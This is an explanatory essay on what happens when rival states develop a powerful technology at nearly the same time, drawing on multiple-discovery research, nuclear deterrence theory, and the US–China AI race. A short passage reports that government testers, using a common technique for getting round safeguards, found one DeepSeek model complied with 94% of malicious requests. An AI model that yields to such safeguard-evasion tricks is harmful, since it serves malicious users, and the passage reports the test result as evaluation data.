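# When rival states develop a powerful technology at nearly the same time: causes, controls and effects on strategic stability

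## What near-simultaneous development is and what strategic stability means

Near-simultaneous development occurs when two or more rival states gain the same capability so close together that none can exploit sole possession for long. The Soviet Union followed the United States to the atomic and hydrogen bombs within a few years, and Chinese companies now trail American ones in artificial intelligence (AI) by months. Governments and scholars disagree about whether this makes the world safer and whether governments can do much to change it. They take most of their vocabulary from the study of nuclear weapons, but their arguments also rest on a pattern in the history of science that people noticed well before those weapons existed.

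### Why rivals find the same things

In 1922 two American sociologists, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, Scheele and Priestley each discovered oxygen, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. Ogburn and Thomas admitted that some entries were doubtful, since one claimant's version was sometimes much more complete than the other's, but coincidence still seemed a poor explanation for so many. They looked instead at the existing technology inventors could build on. Nobody could build a steamboat before boats and steam engines existed, and once both did, somebody was very likely to combine them. People had wanted to fly for centuries, but they couldn't build an airplane without a light,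 powerful engine.

The Columbia University sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the same problem, either because society wants an answer or because earlier research has led them to it. Rival states often meet both conditions. Their scientists read the same journals, at least until governments censor them, and their governments watch each other and want the same weapons. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton went further, claiming that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining.

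That is probably too strong, and Merton himself gave a reason to doubt it. Historians see the scientists who solved a problem but rarely those who tried and failed, so nobody knows how many people must work on a problem to make a solution likely within, say, ten years. Merton warned that if a funder cuts the number of people working on a problem far enough, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

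A list of 148 cases also can't show how common independent discovery is, because it doesn't include the total number of discoveries. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to estimate the rate, and the estimates are low. Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 scientists in 1966, and 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were currently working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten at some point during a project was about 2.5%. Hill and Stein used a database where structural biologists deposit their protein models before publication, which covers nearly the whole field, and found that more than one team had worked on 2.9% of proteins. For American patents, disputes over who invented first suggest a rate closer to 0.02%.

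Even a small yearly chance that someone else will publish an idea adds up over time. If that chance is *p*, the chance that nobody does so in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2 to 3%, an idea that its discoverer drops has a 54 to 67% chance of remaining unpublished for twenty years. With *p* at 10%, which Clancy offers as an illustration for an important idea, that chance falls to 12%.

Important ideas probably do have a higher *p*. In the structural biology data, the most popular cluster of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median cluster. Clancy concludes that several people will probably reach an idea if its importance is clear in advance, but that a second discovery may take decades if the importance becomes clear only afterwards. Governments race for things whose importance they can see in advance, so the higher figure is the better guide to weapons, although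 nobody has measured it for them.

Larger datasets support the same conclusion, though their methods can count papers that aren't independent discoveries of the same thing. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, took 12,564 highly cited papers that had each displaced an older paper as the work to cite, and grouped together those that had displaced the same one. If multiples were rare independent accidents, the group sizes should follow a Poisson distribution, as Merton had assumed. Instead, the distribution had a long tail, with many discoverers for a few problems and very few for most. Li and colleagues take this as support for inevitability, but two papers can displace the same predecessor without having found the same thing. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), a study that included Nobel Prize-winning papers, annotated 80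 papers and classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those the same team had spread its findings over several publications.

Clancy describes two natural experiments in which rivals stopped sharing knowledge. After the First World War broke out, the share of citations that scientists gave to work from the enemy side fell by 85%, and Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the topics of papers on the two sides grew further apart with every year of fighting. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. Shared knowledge therefore matters, and rivals without it do not automatically develop the same ideas at the same time. But the collapse of the Soviet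 Union, which opened up this hidden work, had no obvious large effect on the overall quality of American mathematics. Perhaps the biggest ideas had already reached the other side, or perhaps each side had found them independently.

### Four dates that people confuse

Even when two states make a discovery in the same month, they may acquire the weapon years apart. At least four dates matter:

- the **scientific discovery**, when somebody establishes the principle;
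- the **first working device**, which shows that the principle can do something;
- the **first usable weapon or system**, which soldiers could take into a war;
- the **fielded force**, meaning enough of these weapons, with trained crews and a plan for using them.

Montgomery (2020), in *Double or Nothing?*, similarly distinguishes between inventing a technology, adopting it and transforming armed forces around it, and stresses that a state can fail at each step. It may lack money, materials, supporting technologies or experts. Its officers may add the new weapon to the old organisation without changing that organisation, and gain very little. Such a state lacks what is usually called adoption capacity, the money, skills and organisation that turn an invention into a working force.

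Chyba (2020) uses the aircraft carrier as an example in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*. The British navy introduced the carrier in 1917 but long treated carriers as scouts for its battleships, and it lost the advantage of having them first. Japan and the United States, then upstart naval powers, saw that carriers could change the nature of sea power and deployed them accordingly.

In a hypothetical case, physicists in State A and State B publish the same effect in the same year. State A builds the first device and the first usable weapon, but its generals see the weapon as a supplement to their existing ones. State B builds both later and reorganises its army around the weapon.

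| Step | State A | State B | How far B trails A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific discovery | year 0 | year 0 | level |
| First working device | year 3 | year 4 | 1 year |
| First usable weapon | year 5 | year 8 | 3 years |
| Fielded force | year 16 | year 11 | B is 5 years ahead |

A lag is the time between the first state's reaching a measured capability and a later state's reaching the same one. Depending on which capability is measured, the two states could truthfully be described as level, A as three years ahead, or B as leading. Montgomery notes that a state that quickly obtains a rival's invention may still end up years behind, because the rival has moved on by the time the state has absorbed the copy. Digital technologies spread more easily than machine tools, which can shorten the gap at the early stages, but an army still has to reorganise to use them.

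Rivals also cannot observe all four dates equally well. A country that develops a missile defence has to test it, and other major powers can watch the tests. Chyba contrasts this with cyber weapons and government-held advances in AI, which an adversary may not learn of until they are first used, or even later. A state that cannot tell how much progress its rival has made tends to assume the worst.

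### Deterrence, fear and the first strike

Deterrence means keeping a rival from attacking by convincing it that it would lose more than it gained. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) point out in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* that this assumes the rival weighs losses against gains. States usually deter by threatening retaliation. A defence good enough to make the attack fail can also deter, which strategists call deterrence by denial.

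A threat to retaliate does little to deter an attack if a first strike can destroy the weapons needed to carry it out. A state has a second-strike capability when its forces could survive an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. How a state bases its weapons can matter as much as how many it has. Chyba gives the example of a missile that carries several nuclear warheads. In a silo that the enemy can hit, the missile is a tempting target because one or two incoming warheads could destroy all the warheads it carries. On a submarine that the enemy cannot find, the same missile does not invite such an attack, although its extra warheads may still make the other side worry about being struck by them.

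That worry is one form of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. The second state responds, and both may end up worse off even if neither wanted a fight. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, gives an example from 1962. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that, during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer, American officials had examined a plan for a first strike, and this seems to have been part of why he sent missiles to Cuba.

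Pre-emptive and preventive attacks are easily confused. A state attacks pre-emptively because it believes the enemy is about to strike, and it decides within minutes or days. The economist Thomas Schelling, who set out the theory in 1960, traced the danger to a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". A state attacks preventively because it expects its rival to be stronger later, even if the rival is planning no attack now. When rivals develop a technology at nearly the same time, a state whose lead is about to run out has a preventive motive, while two states with new and poorly protected arsenals have a pre-emptive one. A policy that reduces one motive could easily leave the other unchanged.

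### What counts as stable

Chyba includes both crisis stability and arms-race stability in strategic stability. Crisis stability means that states do not escalate to nuclear use even in a crisis. Each chooses not to because it expects devastating retaliation, and false information or a breakdown in command is unlikely to lead to nuclear use by accident. Arms-race stability means that states have reason to avoid cycles of build-up and response, which cost money and can also produce forces that make striking first tempting. Both ideas apply fairly easily to other weapons. A relationship between rivals is stable when they have little reason to strike first in a confrontation or to build up arms in peacetime out of fear of each other.

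Chyba presents this as a choice, since there is no generally agreed definition. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a use of the term in a joint statement in June 1990. According to PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), the statement tied it closely to "first-strike stability", a narrower, technical matter of what each side's weapons could do to the other's. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, observes that Cold War experts on both sides had generally understood crisis stability in the same way. Acton thinks this leaves out too much, because panic, bad advice and misread signals can also push a leader to strike first. At the other extreme, some officials use "strategic stability" for any peaceful and harmonious state of affairs, which makes the term too broad to explain anything.

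Acton's definition is narrower than Chyba's in one respect. He counts a crisis as unstable only if a state might use nuclear weapons out of fear that the other side is about to do so. Suppose a country is losing a conventional war and fires a nuclear weapon to stop the advance, without expecting a nuclear strike. Crisis stability has failed under Chyba's definition but not under Acton's, because fear of a nuclear strike did not cause the launch. Critics have long complained that wars begin over politics and have little to do with how missiles are arranged. Acton accepts the premise but argues that once politics has brought two states to the brink of war, it would be much better if neither felt that waiting was the more dangerous option.

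Acton reports that much of the Chinese literature treats balance and symmetry as part of strategic stability, so that the classic theory does not directly apply to the United States and China while one is much stronger. That usage makes near-equality stabilising more or less by definition. Chyba's version is more useful here because it leaves open whether equal rivals are in fact less likely to strike or to race.

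Stability can also conflict with governments' other goals. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, points out that Schelling argued for mutual vulnerability between the superpowers, but during the 1961 Berlin crisis he also advised President Kennedy on how to use nuclear weapons to frighten Soviet leaders into backing down. The United States had promised to defend West Berlin against much larger conventional forces, and a perfectly stable nuclear balance would have made that promise harder to believe. A leading state may therefore have reasons to dislike parity other than the risk of a surprise attack.

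### The question and three answers

If a shared research effort tends to arm rivals at about the same time, is that safer or more dangerous than one state holding a long lead, and can policy change it? Chyba notes that rapid diffusion may reduce the advantage of moving first, but that this depends on the forces the states already have.

Some strategists want the leading state to keep its rivals well behind, so that none can challenge it and it has time to handle the technology carefully. Others would accept a balance, reasoning that states that can all retaliate have good reason not to attack one another. A third group thinks both approaches are too dangerous with some technologies and wants rivals to restrain development jointly.

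## The case for keeping rivals well behind

People who want the leading state to stay far ahead usually rely on four premises, though they don't always spell them all out:

1. The technology may give whoever gets it first great power over everybody else, and that power may last.
2. Some states would use such power much worse than others.
3. The leader can stay ahead by denying its rivals something they need.
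4. A long lead also gives the leader time to make the technology safe.

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made a similar argument in the 1980s about molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building objects atom by atom with molecule-sized machines. According to an account by the science writer Ed Regis, quoted by the futurist Michael Anissimov, Drexler reasoned that somebody would develop nanotechnology with or without his help, so it was crucial that the United States, or at least another free democracy, do it first. The first nation to succeed would become the world's dominant power, "the Leading Force", and could build weapons that no other country could defend against.

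Drexler assumed that discoveries are inevitable in the way Merton described. If others will make a discovery anyway, a country that abstains merely lets somebody else go first. But the same reasoning suggests that rivals will follow soon afterwards, so the leader must either win very quickly or find a way to hold them back. Those who want a long lead in AI think governments can hold rivals back by refusing to export advanced chips, which few companies can make.

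### What a lead is supposed to be worth

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to President Trump, wrote in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in The Wall Street Journal, that AI would probably become the most powerful strategic technology in history. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked readers to imagine a data centre with the abilities of 100 million geniuses, with ten million assigned to each of military strategy, drone manufacturing and weapons research. He wrote that a nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

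That is only an analogy, and it assumes that the geniuses' ideas soon become weapons. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, gave a reason for caution in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is over 200 times as large. Chhabra concludes that America must also adopt AI faster, because China could be better placed to exploit it. A sceptic could take the same figures as a sign that a modest lead in software won't produce dominance. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in one model is supposed to turn into military domination.

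Supporters argue that some states would use the power worse than others, and point to the Chinese government's censorship and its surveillance of Xinjiang. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, adds that authoritarian rulers have always depended on human enforcers, which limited what they could do, and that AI may remove that limit. The claim is only comparative, and Amodei's June essay warns that a fully automated drone army could also obey a democratic government's unlawful orders. Someone who shares that worry can still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but will also want strong checks on the leading state.

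### Chips as the thing to deny

Amodei made the case for denial in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released models that came close to American ones on some tasks at lower cost, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen by about 17%. Chip controls might seem pointless if Chinese companies could build such capable models so cheaply.

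Amodei drew the opposite conclusion. He guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of any given level of ability by about a factor of four each year, so a cheaper model was due around then. The novelty was that a Chinese company produced it first. He argued that companies respond to falling costs by spending as much as before, or more, to train smarter models, rather than by buying fewer chips. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027.

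Amodei was certain that American companies would have the millions of chips needed. If China had them too, the world would be bipolar, and he didn't expect the balance to hold. China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its large industrial base, pull ahead. If China couldn't get the chips, the world would be unipolar, though Amodei said it was unclear for how long. Because AI can help to build better AI, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. He was much surer that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips.

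Smuggling didn't change his mind. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. He wrote that traders can hide a billion dollars' worth of business but would struggle to hide ten or a hundred billion. Chhabra considers the machines that make chips even more important. A buyer can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but a country needs a full set of tools to make its own, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. China has plenty of engineers, and in 2024 it added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States, which leaves chips and chipmaking tools as the inputs that other countries can deny it.

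A rough calculation shows how far a shortage of chips might set a country back. Suppose both countries know the same methods, improvements in those methods make every chip *g* times as productive each year, the follower has 1/*k* of the leader's computing power, and neither country's computing power changes. The follower can then match what the leader does today after log *k* / log *g* years. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If *k* is 11 and *g* is 4, Amodei's figure, the lag is about 21 months. If methods improve tenfold each year instead, the lag is about 12 months.

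Rapid progress in methods shortens the follower's lag if the methods spread. Anthropic expects the follower to have trouble keeping up with better methods, because laboratories find them by running many experiments, which also need chips.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In a paper published in May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It attributed the small gap to Chinese companies' talent and two workarounds. The companies gained access to American chips by smuggling them or using data centres outside China. They also used distillation, training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The paper's two scenarios differ mainly in whether Washington stops these workarounds.

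| | Secured lead | Neck-and-neck race |
|---|---|---|
| American policy | Closes gaps in chip controls and acts against distillation | Leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls |
| China's lag in 2028 | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| Use of AI | American systems run much of the world economy | China adopts AI faster at home and sells cheaper systems abroad |
| Security | Defenders repair American networks, and the lead deters aggression | Chinese hackers gain more access to infrastructure in most countries |

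If the United States secured its lead, China would have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for models about as capable as the American models of 2028. Chinese factories couldn't fill the gap in the meantime. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The lead would also attract allies and talented researchers, who would strengthen it further. In a close race, China could gain the advantage even with slightly worse models by putting them to use sooner.

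Each scenario in the paper pairs a policy with an outcome, and the paper leaves out the mixed cases. For example, Washington might tighten every control and China might still be only six months behind.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells some of the most capable models and the measures it recommends would hold back competitors that offer cheaper ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was preparing to go public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire accuses it of using export controls to justify rules that would entrench its own position. Chhabra replies that Anthropic put national security ahead of near-term profit in September 2025, when it cut off companies worldwide with majority Chinese ownership. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure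 American AI dominance* contrasts the company's position with those of Microsoft and Nvidia, and Nvidia has a commercial interest too, since it sells chips. An interested party can be right, but the figures that matter most here, the length of the lag and the effect of controls on it, would be more convincing from someone who sells neither chips nor models.

### Slack: a lead as time for safety

Supporters also want a lead because it gives the leader time to work on safety. If the follower trails by *L* months and advances at a steady pace, the leader can stop advancing for *s* months, work only on safety, and still be *L* − *s* months ahead. A leader that is 18 months ahead can spend a year testing and repairing its systems and remain six months in front. With a lead of three months, it would fall behind in the fourth month of such a pause.

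The leader could also slow down without stopping. If it works at a fraction *f* of its old speed, it loses 1 − *f* months of lead every month, so a lead of *L* months lasts *L* / (1 − *f*) months. At half speed, a lead of 18 months lasts 36 months and a lead of three months lasts six. Whether it slows or stops, the leader has given up *L* months of progress by the time the follower draws level, and it cannot use those months for another slowdown later.

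Amodei suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two of work on making AI behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure. A lead of 12 to 24 months would just about cover that work, but a few months would not. However, a leader that used its whole lead for safety would have no lead left to deter rivals or bargain with them. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, so the American companies have evidently not slowed down enough to use it up.

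The formula also assumes that the leader knows *L*. If the leader knows only that its lead is between three and nine months, it can count on only three. Theft could also erase the lead suddenly. But a follower's reliance on distillation might help a cautious leader, because the follower has less to copy when the leader pauses.

Anthropic makes a weaker claim that doesn't require anyone to pause. It argues that when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, but the paper's figures don't establish it. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American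 models. Closeness alone can't explain such large differences in care between companies in the same race.

### Whether the leader would use the time

Many critics doubt that a leader would use its lead to work on safety. Amodei's account of the industry gives them some support. He wrote in January 2025 that savings from better methods "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models", with only money as a limit. Companies might well use a spare year the same way, to train smarter models.

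The leading country isn't a single decision-maker either. *L* measures the distance between two countries, but an American company considering a delay must also worry about the next American company, which may be only weeks behind. Karpf describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and that race would continue even if China dropped out.

Supporters reply that a government can bind all its companies at once, and will do so more willingly when no foreign rival is close. Companies also sometimes accept checks voluntarily. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) lists voluntary steps the company has taken towards the legislation he proposes. This is some evidence against the critics, though giving evaluators access doesn't by itself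 slow development.

### How the rival responds

A state that is cut off will look for substitutes. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how Chinese companies, short of computing power, turned to better algorithms and engineering to get more out of what they had. Denying China chips may also encourage it to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, and that these methods have not so far made up for the shortage. Chhabra rightly asks where the competition would stand without the controls, though nobody can observe that.

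The political reaction could matter more. In September 2026 Amodei urged Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and China's commerce ministry gave a hostile response, reported by Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement to slow down if it would be permanently second. Being kept behind may even give a state a motive to attack preventively. The physicist Mark Gubrud gave a similar warning in the nanotechnology debate, writing in a paper on the Foresight Institute's website that failing to consider alternatives to unilateral "peace through strength" set a course towards the next world war.

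Anthropic expects a large lead to deter aggression and give Washington something to bargain with. Amodei says he wants to prevent China's military dominance, not to deny it the benefits of AI in medicine and science. His June 2026 essay proposes that democracies form a coalition, share chips with one another, withhold them from adversaries and admit other countries as they meet the coalition's standards, ideally until every country has joined.

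Beijing would have to believe all this, and it has reasons to doubt it. A chip that trains a model for drug discovery can also train one for weapons design, so a ban on chips also restricts peaceful uses. China could instead get the benefits as a customer of American companies, but Anthropic itself refuses to serve users there. American policy may also change before long. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described Washington as still choosing between strict enforcement of the controls and a more transactional approach to China.

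### What would have to be true

The case for a long lead depends on the answers to these questions of fact:

- How large must a lead in AI be before it gives one state power over another, and can the leader turn it into working forces before the rival catches up?
- After rivals have smuggled, rented, copied and built what they can, does denial add years to the lag or only months?
- Do companies and governments with a comfortable lead actually slow down, and does the safety work take less time than the lead provides?
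- Is a state that expects to stay behind more likely to bargain, to race harder or to attack?
- Would a democracy with no equal abroad still obey its own courts and voters once machines could do the work of its soldiers and police?

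## The case that equal capability keeps the peace

Some strategists doubt that a long lead is safe even for the state that holds it. A state that alone has a decisive weapon may want to use it, or threaten to, before the monopoly ends, and other states have reason to fear it and catch up quickly. Once rivals can all retaliate, each has much less to gain from attacking. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued on these grounds that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would make war less likely, though most people expected the opposite.

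Waltz thought that nuclear threats had worked better when only one country could make them. President Truman's threats may have helped to get Soviet troops out of Azerbaijan, in northern Iran, in 1946. Truman's navy secretary gave a speech that seemed to favour a preventive war. But the United States never attacked the Soviet Union's early nuclear facilities, although it could have, so a monopoly doesn't always lead its owner to strike. Waltz wasn't surprised that the monopoly ended, since great powers usually copy a rival's new weapon.

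### Why retaliation deters

Equality alone does not prevent war. In 1914 Germany and France believed their forces were quite evenly matched, and both went to war hoping to win. Waltz, drawing on Schelling, argued that nuclear weapons changed this because a state could now destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

Even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attack. Suppose an attacker values its prize at *G* and the cities it might lose at *L*, and puts the chance of retaliation at *p*. If retaliation would also mean losing the prize, attacking is worthwhile only when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, so *p* must be below *G* / (*G* + *L*). If the cities are worth 99 times as much as the prize, the attacker must be more than 99% sure of escaping retaliation. Generals can rarely promise that. In 1962 the American air force's Tactical Air Command promised that a strike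 on the Soviet missiles in Cuba would destroy 90% of them, but it would not guarantee the rest.

A country that has already lost its cities gains nothing by destroying someone else's, so an attacker might hope that it won't retaliate. Waltz replied that no attacker could safely count on this, and he described the threat of retaliation as one "that leaves something to chance", a phrase he borrowed from Schelling.

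On this reasoning, rivals don't need equal numbers of weapons. Waltz thought it made no difference that America had ten thousand warheads and the Soviet Union six thousand, because neither could disarm the other. James Fearon gives the more extreme example of North Korea in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned by the RAND Corporation and Perry World House. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

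The kind of technology the rivals have therefore matters a great deal. In 1906 the British battleship Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete because its guns had greater range and power. Waltz pointed out that missiles don't become obsolete in that way because they don't have to fight other missiles. Some uses of AI look more like the Dreadnought. If one side's software for breaking into networks regularly beats the other side's software for defending them, being almost equal may give the other side little security.

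### Four conditions

The first condition is that enough weapons must survive an attack. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter complained in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine, that people treated the arms race as "a problem in matching striking forces". Suppose two states each have ten missiles in silos, each missile carries three warheads, and two warheads reliably destroy a silo. The forces are equal, but whichever state fires first can use seven missiles to destroy all ten of the other's and have three left, so neither can safely wait in a crisis. If each state hides three of its missiles at sea, the victim keeps nine warheads and the temptation to strike first largely disappears. Waltz thought nuclear weapons were easy to hide, and suggested that a small state could mix ten real ones with ten dummies.

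Each side must also be able to see that the other can retaliate. Retaliatory forces deter only a rival that believes they exist, and a government that underestimates the other side may attack an equal. According to Kreps's summary, the political scientist Robert Jervis traced the security dilemma to this kind of uncertainty, including doubt about whether a rival's preparations are defensive or offensive. This requirement partly conflicts with the first condition, because a rival that can see exactly where the missiles are can also aim at them. States need to show that they could strike back while hiding the details that would help an enemy prevent it.

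Third, the balance must shift slowly. Even at parity, a side that expects to be helpless next year has a motive to attack first, while it still can. Waltz defended only the slow spread of nuclear weapons, which gives governments time to learn what they can't do with them, and warned that rapid change might be destabilising. When rivals acquire a weapon at nearly the same time, the period in which only one can retaliate is shorter, but both have new and poorly protected arsenals at once.

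The fourth condition is firm control over use. With two equal arsenals, an accident, an unauthorised launch or a response to a false alarm could happen on either side, and fear of retaliation doesn't prevent a launch that nobody in charge intended. Waltz expected new nuclear states to look after their weapons because they had every incentive to do so. In Waltz and Sagan's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate*, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued instead that "more will be worse", because accidents, miscalculation and the biases of military organisations would eventually cause something to go badly wrong. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a blog post, jokes that the debate is unfair because Sagan has to be right just once and Waltz every time. If control had a 1% chance of failing in any year, the chance of at least one failure in fifty years would be about 40%. Nobody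 knows the real figure, and decades without a nuclear war could be the result of either very safe systems or luck.

Waltz also thought two great powers were safer than several, because each knows who threatens it. That two-power world may be ending. *Strategic stability in a new era* (2025) cites an American estimate that China's stockpile will grow from over 500 warheads in 2023 to over 1,000 by 2030. It also reports the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich's argument that no state can match the combined arsenals of two rivals as strong as itself. Waltz could answer that a state doesn't need to match them if enough of its weapons survive to hurt either one. But it would probably need a larger force to survive an attack by both, and each rival may see that force as a threat.

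### Safe enough for small wars

Even if all these conditions hold, equal capability may prevent only the largest wars. In what strategists call the stability-instability paradox, a limited war can look safer when both sides are confident that neither will start an all-out nuclear war. Waltz described the same pattern without using the name. There were not even skirmishes after 1945 along the border between East and West in Europe, where both superpowers had vital interests. But the United States fought for years in South-East Asia, where he thought the outcome mattered little to the balance between the superpowers. People in places that the great powers consider unimportant may benefit little from the stability between those powers.

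The paradox is limited because fear of escalation can deter small wars too. A small war is tempting only if both governments think they can keep it small. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A conventionally weaker state can win if it cares more about the prize. Better AI weapons could still help a state seize marginal territory that its opponent won't risk its own cities to defend. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, thinks preventive attacks on AI projects could be possible for a similar reason. The United States could hardly ignore a bombing campaign against its data centres, but quiet sabotage might not be serious enough to make it retaliate, or might leave it unsure whom to blame.

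### Would faster AI development be safer?

In her paper for the collection, Kreps applies the argument about visibility to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself in many fields. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't judge how close their rivals are. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as examples of what such uncertainty can do. Developing AGI faster would shorten the dangerous period.

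Kreps expects AGI itself to help afterwards. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade might escalate, or how a rival would interpret a military exercise. They would keep their own systems but could agree on common ways of testing them and presenting the results. Even if their forecasts only partly agreed, each side would have a better idea of how the other saw the risks.

She assumes that governments can see published test results, the scale of computing power and other signs of progress. She admits that a state which reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't, and that China might prefer secrecy. Her argument seems to depend mostly on this visibility. Slow development that everyone could observe would also reduce uncertainty, and would leave more time to respond. It's unclear why the ambiguity should end when AGI arrives, since the systems would presumably keep improving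 and governments would wonder what their rivals' latest ones could do.

Miles Brundage, another contributor, adds to these doubts by arguing that speed is itself a danger. The Cold War balance took years of diplomacy and strategic thought to stabilize, whereas AI could transform the situation within weeks or months. Automated forces might also escalate a clash before anyone could use a hotline. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, but Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, there may be no long period of ambiguity to cut short.

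Fearon doubts that leaders could easily tell whether a model's advice was better than their own guesses or badly misleading, because nobody can run a war between the United States and China a hundred times to check its predictions. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe question how much governments would see of each other's military AI. The same AI can run a delivery network or a drone swarm, and open commercial development can provide cover for military work. Telling civilian from military uses could require inspectors to examine military and commercial secrets.

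Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless expect the major powers to reach rough parity. They think uncertainty may help keep the peace, because a state will hesitate to exploit a lead when it doesn't know how large the lead is or how long it will last. Kreps expects uncertainty to make states lash out. Both effects are plausible, and Mueller suggests that the outcome depends on what leaders believe. He therefore advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for it militarily, especially when its rival is already nervous.

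### Gubrud's objection: arsenals that double

Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) accepts that nuclear weapons produced a stalemate between equals but argues that not every powerful technology will. Like Drexler, he was thinking of molecule-sized machines, which he called assemblers, and he stressed that they could also build copies of themselves. He expected several countries to develop assemblers at about the same time, and thought this would make war more likely.

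Part of Gubrud's argument concerns how fast assemblers could multiply. If they double in number every *d* minutes, a country that starts *t* minutes late is behind by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) while the growth lasts. He thought *d* might be as low as fifteen minutes. At that speed, countries that were equal by any ordinary measure could become very unequal within hours. A country that started an hour late would be outnumbered sixteen to one, and he thought an advantage of only a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. If arsenals instead doubled once a year, the arsenal of a rival three months ahead would be only about 19% larger.

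Growth would slow once each side ran short of materials and energy, perhaps within hours. But the slowdown could make matters worse, because the side in front would know its advantage was about to disappear. A weaker country might start building in secret to get ahead, then feel it had to attack when its rival noticed. A stronger country might attack as soon as it saw the weaker one catching up.

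Gubrud then supposed that the two sides stayed exactly equal. He expected their forces to mingle in the oceans and in space, which no country owns, with huge numbers of small weapons close to their targets. Swarms of sensors would find the submarines that had made the nuclear balance stable. An attacker could strike everywhere at once, while the victim's warning could travel no faster than light and would take time to process. As the forces grew denser, the distances between them would shrink and the advantage of striking first would increase.

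Gubrud thought advanced AI could create similar problems even without assemblers. Human workers and soldiers get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight, which had limited the pace of earlier arms races. A fully automated military industry would not have those limits. It could also build more of itself, although he expected ordinary factories to multiply much more slowly than assemblers. He concluded that deterrence would become obsolete and that countries would ultimately need a single security system.

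The fifteen-minute figure came from conceptual designs, so the sixteen-to-one ratio is only an illustration. But his reasoning about growth applies to any weapon that states can multiply quickly compared with the lag between them.

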